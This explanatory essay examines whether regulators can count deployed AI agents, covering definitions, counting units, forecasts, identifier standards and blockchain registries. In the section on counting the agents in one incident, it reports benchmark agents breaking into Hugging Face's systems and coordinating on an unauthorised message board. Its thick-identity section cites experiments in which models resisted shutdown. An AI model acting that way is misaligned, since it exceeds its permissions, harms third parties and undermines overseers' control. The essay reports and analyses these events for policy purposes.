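# Can Regulators Count Deployed AI Agents, and Does It Matter If They Cannot?

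## What it would mean to count AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a payment service, that takes actions towards a goal with limited human supervision. An agent can buy a plane ticket, for example, rather than just suggest a flight. People already use agents to go through their email, check bank balances and compare phone plans, and companies run them in finance, technology and office work. Some governments have begun to propose official registers of agents, roughly like the ones they have long kept for cars and guns, that would record who is responsible for each agent. It is unclear whether a regulator could use such a register, or any other method, to count the agents at work in an economy, and how much it would gain from knowing the number.

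### From instruction to action

Liina Vahtras, Estonia's economy and industry minister, has used the example of flight booking to explain why the state should take an interest in agents, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

Suppose someone in Tallinn asks an app to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday, pick an aisle seat and pay with their card. The app sends this instruction to a language model in a data centre, along with a list of tools the model may call. The model returns a short structured request, in effect "search flights, Tallinn to Lisbon, Friday". Ordinary software around the model runs the search on a travel site and feeds the results back to the model as text. The model then returns a request to open one of the fares, and another to fill in the passenger's name. This continues until the airline's system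 has taken the money and issued a seat number. The traveller may see only the final confirmation.

The "agent" here is a loop that runs between several companies' computers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "scaffolding" to mean the software that structures calls to the model so that it can pursue a goal, including memory, planning steps and tools. The paper does not count a language model without any scaffolding as an agent.

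They also treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it when people specify less of its behaviour in advance, when its behaviour is more directed at a goal, when it affects the world more directly, and when it can pursue the goal for longer. An image classifier ranks low on this scale, while the flight booker ranks fairly high, though less so if it stops for approval before each payment. The point at which a system becomes "an agent" is a matter of choice, so anyone who wants to count agents has to choose it first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products that academic researchers compiled, reviews the existing definitions without choosing one.

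The traveller in this story is both the agent's user and its principal. The term "principal" comes from the law and economics of delegation and means the person or organisation that authorises an agent to act on its behalf. The user and the principal are often different. When an office assistant tells an agent to book the sales team's flights, the assistant is the user and the company is the principal.

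### Who can see a running agent

Booking that one seat involves a chain of parties, each with a different view of what happened.

The developer built the system. There may be several developers, since one company can train the language model and another write the scaffolding. Building a system doesn't reveal how it is later used, so a developer that only licenses out its model may never learn that the trip to Lisbon took place. Many developers do learn of it, but only because they also play the next role.

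The deployer, the firm or person that operates the agent or serves it to users, is in by far the best position to observe it. The instruction, the search results, the card details and the booking request all pass through the deployer's systems. But some deployers serve only the model, and users attach their own scaffolding to it, as early enthusiasts did when they connected the AutoGPT framework to OpenAI's GPT-4. Such a deployer receives a stream of model calls and has to work out whether they come from one agent, several agents or a person chatting.

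*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides the deployer's work between an application developer, which runs the product people use, and a model host, which runs the model behind it. Its example is Duolingo Max, a language-learning app through which people interacted with GPT-4. Both parties receive the data, but the app's maker and its users often expect the host to respect their privacy, and some hosts sell that privacy as part of their service. When Chan and colleagues were writing, cloud companies already offered certain customers a model service with no logging, and Google's version kept records for only 72 hours. A regulator who asked these services for the previous month's activity would have found no records to count.

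The user sees the instruction and the result, and may have no idea whether the agent started helpers of its own along the way.

The compute provider supplies the hardware, typically as a cloud service. It can see how much computing each customer uses, so it can notice a very large deployment but not a single flight booking. Even heavy use doesn't show that a customer is running agents, because training a new model and serving an ordinary chatbot use the same sort of chips.

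The tool and service providers at the far end, in this case the travel site, the airline and the bank, each see only the requests that reach their own systems. The airline has a record of a search and a purchase, but not of the hotel that the same agent booked elsewhere a minute later. It may not even know that an agent was involved. Many services offer an API, an interface meant for software, but an agent can instead click through the website as a person would.

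All this assumes that a deployer exists. Anyone with the right equipment can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to copy, and use it to run an agent. A host or cloud firm still handles the data if they rent servers, but if they run the agent at home or in a company's own server room, the hosts become what Stein and colleagues call "diffuse, small actors", and collecting data from them at scale is difficult. A user can also build one agent out of models from two deployers. Each deployer then holds part of the record, and a regulator who added up their reports would count that agent twice.

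Some agent activity doesn't go through deployers at all, and Chan and colleagues gave no figure for how much in 2024. They judged that deployers probably account for a substantial fraction of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through deployers and because using a deployer is easier than running a model oneself. That seems reasonable, but it depends on a gap in quality between closed and open-weight models that could narrow. "A substantial fraction" is also too vague to use for correcting a count.

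Regulators want what the same paper calls visibility, which is information about "where, why, how, and by whom" people use AI agents. This includes agents that a company runs only for itself as well as those it offers to the public, and the paper suggests that the internal ones might matter especially in places like banks and cloud firms. It assesses three ways of getting this information: labels on an agent's requests and outputs, live monitoring of its behaviour, and logs that investigators can read afterwards.

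That definition of visibility does not include the number of agents. Chan and colleagues do say that statistics compiled from agent labels could inform governments about how far agents operate in high-risk settings, so visibility can produce a count. But a regulator could have excellent visibility into the agents at one bank without knowing the national total. Visibility can also reduce privacy, because as agents take over more of what people do, records of agent activity reveal more about users' lives. Partly for that reason, Chan and colleagues held back from recommending immediate adoption of their measures.

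### Registers, measurements and estimates

People can arrive at a figure for the number of AI agents in several ways, and the method greatly affects what a regulator can do with the figure.

A register is a list on which owners, or whoever else is responsible for agents, must enter them. Its main advantage is that each entry leads to someone responsible for the agent. Its total is only the number of entries, which leaves out agents whose owners never signed up and may include agents that have been switched off. A register's coverage, the statistical term for the share of the real population it includes, can only be determined with outside evidence.

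A measurement is a count made from existing records, such as billing data, server logs or public software listings, so nobody has to sign up for anything. Its weakness is that the unit counted depends on the records. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) draws on 177,000 tools that developers have made available to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard for connecting agents to software and data. These tools provide a lot of evidence about what agents can do, but the number of tools is not a count of agents, because a popular tool may serve a great many agents and an abandoned one none. The study presents tool monitoring as a complement to interviews and platform data. It also cites earlier work on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, which measured use in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Programming accounted for 58% of those tokens.

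An estimate infers a figure from a sample or a related quantity. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) gathered details of 69 deployed agents from the people who work on them. The agents were spread over 26 fields of use, and 92.5% served human users rather than other software. These findings are useful, but turning them into national figures would require knowing how the 69 agents relate to all the others, and there is no list of the others from which to draw a proper sample.

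Surveys of businesses do not have this problem, because governments already have lists of businesses. The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 firms every two weeks, out of 1.2 million in total (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). This gives a sound estimate of the share of firms that use AI, but not of the number of agents, because a firm with one agent and a firm with fifty thousand both answer "yes".

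Other estimates start from hardware. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, a summary of research by the group Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) used projected memory shipments to estimate how many AI chips could be built, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They concluded that the computing power produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. These figures measure capacity, which puts some limit on the number of agents but gives little indication of how many will actually run.

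### The position in December 2026

No country appears to have an economy-wide count of AI agents. The evidence is mostly the absence of any such figure, but the timing of the first identity schemes also suggests it. As late as June 2026, *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (Aldane, 2026) described a plan merely to give agents an official identity as probably a world first.

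Existing efforts are partial. Estonia's register was still a draft in late October, and Daily Baltic reported that the government had cut it back to one agent per individual, with companies left out at first. China has a national standard that gives agents "digital ID cards", as described in Cao's *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (2026). In the United States, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Outside government, the AI Agent Index documents 30 agent products in depth. According to the index, some basic questions still have no clear answer, including who develops the most important systems and in which fields they operate.

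Official statistics come closest to covering a whole economy, but they count businesses rather than agents. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of UK firms, conducted between January and April. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the share of firms using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. The previous year's wave, *AI Adoption Research*, did ask about agents, and 7% of the firms that used AI said they had adopted "agentic" AI, which is about 1% of all UK businesses. With adoption growing this fast, that figure is probably well out of date.

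The American survey shows how much wording can affect the results, even for a question much simpler than how many agents a firm runs. Until the autumn of 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and in September of that year between 7% and 13% said yes, depending on their size. In November it broadened the question to AI in any business function. By October 2026 the share among firms with 250 or more staff was 40.7%. The rise reflects both real growth and the new question, and Willison's chart marks the two series as not comparable.

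### Feasibility and importance

A regulator trying to do better than this would have some records to work with. Stein and colleagues listed data that governments could request from model hosts, including the total volume of model use and its breakdown by industry and region. They also cited a precedent in Britain's statistics office, which receives aggregated data from payment companies. Whether these records could yield a count of agents, with a known margin for those that deployers cannot see, depends on technical details and on how many people have reasons to avoid detection.

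The other question is what the count would be for. Chan and colleagues describe a regulator who hears that an agent is running financial scams, matches the label on its transactions to a file that identifies the deployer, and has the deployer investigate the agent or shut it down. The regulator can do all of this without knowing how many agents there are. They also describe large numbers of agents moving money or data in the same way at the same moment and overloading a market or a server. There the danger comes entirely from the number of agents, since no single agent is doing anything wrong. Stein and colleagues concede that figures on the size of a system's user base are coarse and that a survey might do instead. A regulator with a limited budget has to decide which of these situations it is preparing for before it can say whether a count is worth the expense.

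## What counts as one agent

The number of agents in an economy depends on what counts as one agent, and reasonable definitions give counts that differ by factors of thousands.

Take an imaginary insurer that buys one agent product, built on one language model, to handle claims. Its staff set the product up in twelve ways, one for each line of insurance, each with its own instructions and access to files. On an ordinary day the system works through 3,000 claims. For each claim, one agent takes charge and starts four sub-agents, helpers that each do part of the job, such as reading the photographs or checking the policy. All five run for 20 minutes. The insurer could give any of these answers to a regulator who asked how many agents it has:

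| Unit | What one of them is | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A trained language model | 1 |
| Product | An agent system that a vendor sells or a firm builds | 1 |
| Configured agent | A saved set-up with its own instructions, tools and permissions | 12 |
| Task run | One job, from instruction to result | 3,000 a day |
| Running instance | One running copy, with its own task and memory | 15,000 started a day, about 208 running on average |
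| Principal | The person or organisation the agent acts for | 1 |

All of these are true.

### How each unit breaks down

Models are the easiest to count, but the count is almost no use for measuring scale, because a model counts as one however many copies are running. Counting models also requires deciding when a changed model becomes a new one, since developers update their models and customers retrain them on their own data.

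The AI Agent Index catalogued 30 products, presumably choosing products as its unit because they have names and vendors. But a product may have one customer or a million. A firm that assembles an agent from free components may have no product to list, and one vendor's product can pass part of a job to another vendor's.

The configured agent is roughly what a company's IT department lists as an agent. Copying can raise this count without changing the work. If an office replaces one assistant shared by 500 salespeople with a personal duplicate for each, the count goes from 1 to 500. An agent that somebody made for a demonstration and forgot about also counts until somebody deletes it.

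Sub-agents distort a count of running instances the most. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot advertises as able to direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. An engineer who turns on such a feature can raise the count from 1 to 101, and the customer may not notice any difference. An instance may also stop in the evening and a new one pick up its notes the next morning, in which case the firm has used two instances for what its staff would call one agent. If two instances pool their notes and continue as one, the count drops, though nothing the staff would care about has been switched off.

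Counting task runs avoids the sub-agent problem, since sub-agents belong to the run that started them. But firms divide their work into runs differently. The insurer logs 3,000 runs a day because it starts a new run for each claim. A competitor that gives one agent a standing instruction to process claims as they arrive would log a single run lasting all year.

Principals, the people or firms that agents act for, are the most stable unit to count, because copying an agent doesn't copy its owner. But for the same reason, the count would not change if every firm in the country went from ten agents to ten thousand. Counting principals also gets difficult when an agent works for several people at once, or hires an outside service whose own agents answer to someone else.

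Better technical information would not settle which unit is right. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which eight customers post 64 route-planning tasks, and 16 software providers, plus an exact copy of each one's planning skill, carry them out. The simulation was run under three sets of rules. If each copy enters the market as a new supplier, there are 40 participants at the end. If the original owner only licenses out the copied skill, there are 24, plus 64 temporary executors that each do one task, never hold an account and then disappear. If each copy is a successor that takes on some of the original's commitments, there are again 40, but 16 of them share duties with the provider they came from.

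The tasks completed, the routes taken and the time needed were the same under all three rules. Because this is a toy model in which every task succeeded, it can't show which rules would work best. But it shows that the number of agents can be partly a legal decision, which a regulator has to make before it sends out a form.

### Agents running and agents started

Counts of instances and runs also need a time period. The number of agents running at a given moment is a stock, like the number of cars on the road at noon. The number that start during a day is a flow, like the number of car journeys. A simple formula, which queueing theorists know as Little's law, connects them:

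average number running = starts per unit of time × average duration

Suppose people start ten million agent runs a day and each lasts six minutes. That is 60 million minutes of running time in a day of 1,440 minutes, so about 42,000 runs are under way at once on average. One newspaper could correctly report ten million agents by counting the runs started that day, and another could correctly report 42,000 by counting the average number running at once.

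The average can be well below the peak. If all ten million runs took place within the same eight working hours, about 125,000 would be running at any moment during those hours and none at night. A regulator worried about agents overloading a market would want the peak number.

Long runs also make up a much larger share of the stock than of the flow. Suppose that 10,000 of the ten million runs last all day instead of six minutes. They would account for one start in a thousand but nearly a fifth of the agents running at any moment. A snapshot and a log of starts would therefore give very different pictures of what agents do, and the long-running, lightly supervised agents that a regulator might worry about most would be far more visible in the snapshot.

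The formula can also help compare figures from different sources. Li and Bye's hardware estimate is a stock, since it concerns how many agents the available chips could run at once, while a deployer's billing records are closer to a flow. Comparing them requires the average duration of a run, which depends on where a run begins and ends, so the comparison still depends on the choice of unit.

### The units behind industry forecasts

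The best-known forecast, from the market research firm IDC, is that there will be 1.3 billion AI agents by 2028. Microsoft (2025) cited it when launching Agent 365, a product that companies use to track their agents, and a footnote attributes it to an IDC "Info Snapshot" that Microsoft sponsored. Microsoft did not say what counted as one agent. Reuters' *Microsoft launches tracker to manage autonomous AI in the workplace* (2025) described the same number as agents "automating office work". Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, published the following March, described them as agents "in circulation". The first description suggests agents that are running, but the second could include saved set-ups that nobody has opened for months.

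IDC's later forecast is clearer. *Agent Adoption* (2025) projects more than a billion "actively deployed" agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025, and its slide describes them as active per day. The unit therefore appears to be an agent that does something on a given day, rather than one that exists at a given moment or one that is started during a given period. The total combines agents built into other applications, standalone agents, agents that customers configure with little or no code, and custom-built agents. IDC does not explain whether an agent built into an office program counts once, once per customer or once per user, and the answer could change the total enormously. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026), a set of IDC slides, shortens the forecast to "1 billion AI agents worldwide by 2029", omitting the word "active".

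The newer of IDC's two forecasts gives a lower headline number for a later year. IDC may have become less optimistic, stopped counting idle agents, or both.

It is also unclear what IDC means by its forecast of 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls" a day. IDC expects the billion agents to carry out 217 billion actions a day, or about 217 each, which seems plausible. But 3.7 trillion tokens/calls would be only about 17 per action, and language models normally use hundreds or thousands of tokens to take one action, so the figure can hardly be a plain count of tokens.

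Microsoft also counts agents that already exist. It announced in March 2026 that tens of millions of agents had appeared in the Agent 365 registry within two months, a figure that Fortune (2026) repeated. IDC's forecast implies about 25 million active agents worldwide in 2025, so the customers of one product, still in preview, had a number of the same order or higher. A likelier explanation than growth is that the registry lists agents whether or not anyone uses them. Microsoft describes it as an inventory of agents that have an ID in its system or that a company has chosen to register, with unapproved "shadow" agents to be added later. The unit is therefore close to the configured agent.

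Microsoft's figures for its own staff support this. The company could see more than 500,000 agents internally, and over 28 days they produced a little over 65,000 responses a day for employees, or about one response per agent every eight days. Even if every response on a given day came from a different agent, about 87% of the agents would have produced none. Some of those might have been working in the background, but a large majority of Microsoft's agents seem to have been doing very little. The number of responses is therefore a better measure of how much work agents do at Microsoft than the number of agents.

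### Counting the agents in one incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident led to some of the most careful counts of agents so far. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board that they were not supposed to have, and about 700 took part in the attack.

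Here, each run counts as one agent. A run is one attempt at a benchmark task, with one transcript of the agent's actions and reasoning. Counting models or companies in the same event would give much smaller numbers, since nearly all the agents ran on just two models and all belonged to one company.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. They used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. They worked from about 1.2 million message board entries, which reduced to more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

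For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI searched for every run that had interacted with the board and found 1,196. A count based only on the first batch would have missed more than three quarters of the agents.

To check coverage, the researchers took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because those transcripts had gaps, they captured only a little over 90% of the activity itself, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere. The material was far too long for three people to read, so AI agents did most of the reading, using sub-agents of their own. One of these sub-agents missed a large amount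 of data while preparing an early chart, and the researchers took some time to notice.

The figure of 700 depends on a judgement about what counts as taking part, and METR notes that some agents may have joined only briefly. The counts are still good, but they were about as easy to obtain as such counts will ever be, because a single company held the logs, wanted to help, and had to account for only about a week. A regulator counting agents spread over hundreds of deployers would have none of these advantages.

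### Thin and thick identity

Once OpenAI had its logs, it was at least clear whose agents they were. The law professors Arbel and Salib and the philosopher Goldstein begin their article with an imaginary case in which nobody can tell whose the agents are.

In a hypothetical case set in 2030, a householder lets the Claude app fix a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on GPT-7. A group of small open-weight Qwen agents examines the router and nearby access points, and consults MeshBoost, a network-mapping service with AIs of its own. The household's Alexa coordinates with them all. The connection improves. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist. The logs show that something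 calling itself a Claude agent approved one of the connections, but nobody will admit to having run it.

In this story, the original Claude agent and its seventeen copies could count as eighteen agents, or as one, since they all began identical. If working together is enough to make several systems one agent, the GPT-7 service and the Qwen agents might be part of that agent too.

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. One part, thin identity, means connecting each action by an AI to the human principal behind it. They compare it to the "know your customer" rules that require banks to find out who is behind a transaction. This is hard because people who might be liable have a reason to hide their connection to an agent, and starting another instance is far easier than stealing someone's identity or setting up a shell company. The technical side, including what happens to a label when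 an agent copies itself, depends on how agent identifiers are designed.

Thick identity means telling the agents apart by sorting them into lasting units that each have stable and coherent goals. This would let the law penalise an agent directly. The article argues that agents already make many decisions that no human reviews, and that their goals can differ from what their developers and users intended. The people behind them often can't foresee or monitor what they do, and may be bankrupt, abroad or dead. But a system that pursues goals will respond to penalties, so the threat of losing money or computing power could deter it.

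A penalty deters only if it falls on the right agent. The article illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing deters Betty. If both are content as long as either one gets her way, punishing one achieves nothing, and the law would have to treat them as a single agent. So the law has to draw the boundaries between agents according to their goals.

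Nobody knows how to draw those boundaries, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can't reliably read an AI's goals from its internal workings, and similar behaviour can come from different goals. An agent can also change piece by piece, through a new model version, new instructions and new memories, until it is unclear whether it is still the same agent. The boundaries may also differ between models. The article cites experiments by Palisade Research in which models that already resisted being shut down resisted more when told that this was their only copy and that they would never run again. This suggests that some models behave as though the survival of a copy matters to them, which would be a reason to group their copies together.

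The Hugging Face incident shows how hard the goal test would be to apply. The 700 agents worked on a common project, and METR found that some agents on the board risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. That is a fair reason to call them one agent. But each had begun with its own task, and their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. METR did not need to settle the question, because separating the runs was enough to establish what each had done.

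A regulator of deployers might reply that it can regulate an agent's owner without judging the agent, and for most purposes this seems right.

A deployer that is liable for harm it could not foresee still has a reason to restrict the agent's permissions, buy insurance or leave the agent switched off. Arbel and colleagues object that such liability would be like holding only Walmart responsible when an employee commits murder. But a deployer can do things with an agent that Walmart can't do with an employee. It can, if imperfectly, read a record of everything the agent did, limit what the agent is able to do, and run it through a thousand trials before deploying it.

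The case for thick identity is stronger when the principal has disappeared or has no money, or when an agent has long run unattended. Even then, a penalty only works if the agent has something to lose. The article therefore proposes the "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and be sued, and each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since otherwise they might lose the company's resources. Badly organised companies would eventually run out of money. The article predicts that coherent agents would emerge from this process, though nobody has tried it.

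Under this plan the state would keep a registry of companies with named human owners, and the official count would be the number of companies. The state would not have to sort AIs by their goals, so even the main proposal for achieving thick identity requires the regulator to establish only thin identity. An investigator would still need records that separate one run from another, and a way to find every agent with the same model and set-up when one is faulty, but neither requires a theory of the agents' goals.

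## How agent identifiers work and what they can count

An investigator needs a label that stays attached to what an agent does in order to tell one run from another or find every agent with the same set-up. The usual proposal is an agent identifier, which can range from a line in a web request to an entry on a blockchain. A regulator who had all the identifiers could count them, but what the total meant would depend on how they work.

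### One identified request

Suppose the insurer's motor-claims agent needs a repair quote from a garage's website. No finished standard covers the whole exchange, but two drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, together cover most of it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation gives its agents identities and permissions. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent signs a web request. Employees of companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Cloudflare wrote the drafts. By September 2026, IETF working groups had taken up both, and Kasselman and colleagues' draft had a successor under a new name.

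When the agent starts, the insurer's identity system checks what software is running and where. It then assigns an identifier made up of the insurer's domain and a path, such as "claims/motor", and issues a credential, a digital document that ties the identifier to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's software signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The draft forbids giving the language model itself access to the credential. This prevents the model from revealing the private key if it reads text on a web page that was written to trick it.

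A claims handler then tells the agent, in ordinary language, to get a quote for a dented door. The agent's identity shows which agent is acting but not what it may do, so its software works out what access the task needs and requests it from an authorisation server. The request uses OAuth, the standard that lets one app read your calendar in another. The handler's identity is included in both the access decision and the audit record, so the insurer can later see on whose behalf the agent acted.

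To sign the request, the software adds three lines to it. One holds the signature, and another lists what the signature covers, when it expires and which key made it. The third gives the web address where the insurer publishes its public keys. The signature has to cover at least the garage's domain. If it covers little else, anyone who intercepts the request can reuse the signature on any page of the garage's site until it expires. The draft therefore recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, and it lets the sender cover the exact page too.

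The garage's server fetches the public keys from the insurer's address, or uses a copy it already has, and checks the signature. A valid signature proves that someone who holds one of the insurer's keys signed the message. It does not prove that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request. Meunier and Major leave delegation out of their protocol, so proof of the handler's permission has to be sent separately.

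If the agent malfunctions and requests thousands of quotes, the insurer can remove the key from its published list, although a garage with an old copy may keep accepting the key for a while. The insurer can also decline to renew the credential. Kasselman and colleagues favour credentials that expire quickly, partly to avoid having to tell everyone when one is no longer valid. The garage can block the insurer's address. These measures cut the agent off from services that check identities, but it keeps running until the insurer stops it. A dishonest operator can also abandon a blocked address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since their protocol is for honest clients who want sites to recognise them.

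### Design choices

*Visibility into AI Agents* sets out three decisions for anyone who designs an identifier, and each affects what a regulator could count.

One design choice is which outputs carry the identifier. Adding a line to a software request is easy, but a determined user can often remove a watermark from an image. A designer might also want identifiers only on significant actions, such as purchases or requests for computing power above some threshold. A count based on purchases would then leave out every agent that never buys anything.

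Who can read the identifier also matters. Chan and colleagues note that in a payment, the bank, the other party, the company that runs the bank's software interface or other agents might all have some use for it. A follow-up paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), suggests showing different parts to different readers, so that only a government authority could see the user's name, for example. Some restriction seems necessary, because a long-lived identifier could be used to track its user from site to site, as a cookie can.

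An identifier can either name a particular agent or only show that some agent is present, and this choice matters most for counting. With the second kind, a business such as a garage could count the automated requests it receives but not the agents sending them, because a thousand requests might come from a thousand agents or from one. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes an identifier with one part for the system and one for the instance. An investigator could use the system part to find every agent of the same kind and the instance part to pick out one of them.

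In the paper, an instance is roughly one chat session with one user. Under its rules, a session that the user saves and reopens should keep its identifier. If the user asks for a different answer and continues from both versions, each branch should get its own identifier. An agent assembled from several existing instances should get a new identifier, while its components keep theirs. If a customer retrains the model, the system part of the identifier should change. These rules are sensible for tracing an incident, but they also mean that a user can raise the count of agents by regenerating an answer and continuing from both versions.

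An identifier is only a string of characters, so the useful information is in a file attached to it, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card. A full card would describe the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents. It would also give the particular agent's goals, tools and permissions, and name the user, the developers and the compute provider. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a similar list for agents that make payments, adding their authority over a digital wallet. The version now under discussion for signed web requests contains less information. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) describes a file that gives a bot's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys.

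Cards go out of date, and people can forge or misuse identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* lists three attacks. Someone could alter an identifier on its way to the recipient, which ordinary web encryption guards against, or invent one in somebody else's name, which digital signatures guard against. Someone could also attach a genuine identifier to the wrong agent, which is harder to prevent because something has to bind the identifier to each output. If the binding fails, investigators may accuse an innocent user, so the paper advises against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence. It recommends only limited trials, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people, and would still let agents without identifiers use services.

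### Sub-agents and their parents

The same paper gives an example of how identifiers could work when agents create other agents. A user sets up an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different deployers. Each sub-agent has to give the telephone company an identifier that names its deployer and links to the identifier of the agent that created it. The company stores the sub-agent's identifier with the record of each call. When victims complain, the police take the identifiers to the deployers, with a warrant if they need one, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

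The paper acknowledges that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, but more slowly. The scammer could also pick a deployer that doesn't issue identifiers, unless the telephone company refused to connect calls without them.

Parent links would solve much of the problem that sub-agents create for counting. If the insurer's 15,000 instances a day each had an identifier that pointed to its parent, a regulator could trace them back to 3,000 lead agents and report either number. But the links break easily. If a user copies the text of one session into a new one by hand, the deployer will see two unrelated sessions.

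Current standards don't reliably record these links either. Under Meunier and Major's protocol, a request can carry several signatures, and one signer can cover another's signature, which shows that both were involved in the request. Meunier and Major explicitly state that this doesn't amount to delegation. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe that existing audit systems often capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what to whom. Their May draft proposes an architecture for connecting these records.

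### What a total would count

Under the signed-request protocol, the insurer could publish all its keys at one web address and would then add one to a national total, however many agents it runs. The total would therefore count operators that choose to sign. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent, but they define an agent as a "workload", a piece of running software that the organisation itself names. The insurer might create one workload for each of its twelve set-ups, which would give it twelve identifiers, whereas identifying every instance would produce 15,000 a day.

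Counting credentials would be worse than counting identifiers. An agent that runs all day on credentials that last an hour uses 24 of them, so shortening credential lifetimes to improve security would raise the count even if the number of agents stayed the same.

The number of identifiers ever issued can only rise, so it doesn't show how many agents are active. Estimating that requires knowing when each agent stopped, and nothing in particular prompts an agent to report that it has finished its work.

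### ERC-8004 as a test

Most of these schemes are too new to have produced a total. An exception is ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on blockchains, which are public databases, copied on many computers, that anyone can write to for a fee. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and spread to others, including BNB Chain and Base, within about two weeks. Anyone who pays the fee can list an agent, and nobody checks that it exists. They receive a numbered token, which can point to a file describing the agent and how to reach its services.

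These entries should be easy to count because every registration is public and permanent. ASPERN, a tracking site, reports 941,317 registrations, 703,467 distinct owners, and readable cards for 203,619 entries (22%).

Three research papers allow a check. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration on three chains up to 13 May. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses totals for 26 chains, taken from a public registry service on 3 August. A revised version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) uses data from 16 chains up to 1 September.

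| Source | Date in 2026 | Ethereum | BNB Chain | Base | All chains covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | 13 May | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 | 173,473 |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 August | 29,172 | 238,206 | 40,591 | 386,665 |
| *Web3 x AI Agents* | 1 September | 50,657 | 324,450 | 80,641 | 530,266 |
| ASPERN | Live counter | – | – | – | 941,317 |

Growth can't explain all the differences, because the August figures for Ethereum and Base are lower than those for May, and registrations on a blockchain don't disappear. The registry service that Jin and colleagues used probably omits some registrations. The September figures seem more reliable. Each chain numbers its agents in order, and Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* has shown agent number 357,490 on BNB Chain and 95,658 on Base. Both numbers are somewhat above the September totals, as expected for a later reading.

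ASPERN's total is about 411,000 higher than September's, and the chain data don't account for the gap. The explorer's readings for BNB Chain and Base add only about 48,000. The chains missing from the September count look too small to explain much of the rest, since the 23 smaller chains in Jin and colleagues' data had fewer than 80,000 registrations in total in August. ASPERN may include test networks, count some entries twice, or cover a chain that has grown very quickly. Until somebody explains the difference, about 530,000 at the start of September is the better-supported figure.

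The owner counts differ just as much. *Web3 x AI Agents* found at most 321,100 addresses that had registered an agent, less than half of ASPERN's figure for owners. Registrants and owners can differ because some platforms register agents and then transfer them to other addresses. One account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new tokens and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. One person can also hold thousands of addresses, so neither figure is a count of people.

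ASPERN's 22% is also hard to confirm. Xiong and colleagues found a valid registration file for 29% of entries on Ethereum, 83% on BNB Chain and 27% on Base, or about 57% overall. The dates, chains and tests all differ, so both figures could be right. A readable file is also weak evidence of a working agent. Xiong and colleagues found a valid file that declared at least one service for only 3% of entries on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Chain and 15% on Base, or about 7% overall. That is much closer to ASPERN's result, which was service addresses in 50,269 cards, about 5% of its registrations.

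### Dead, duplicate, false and missing entries

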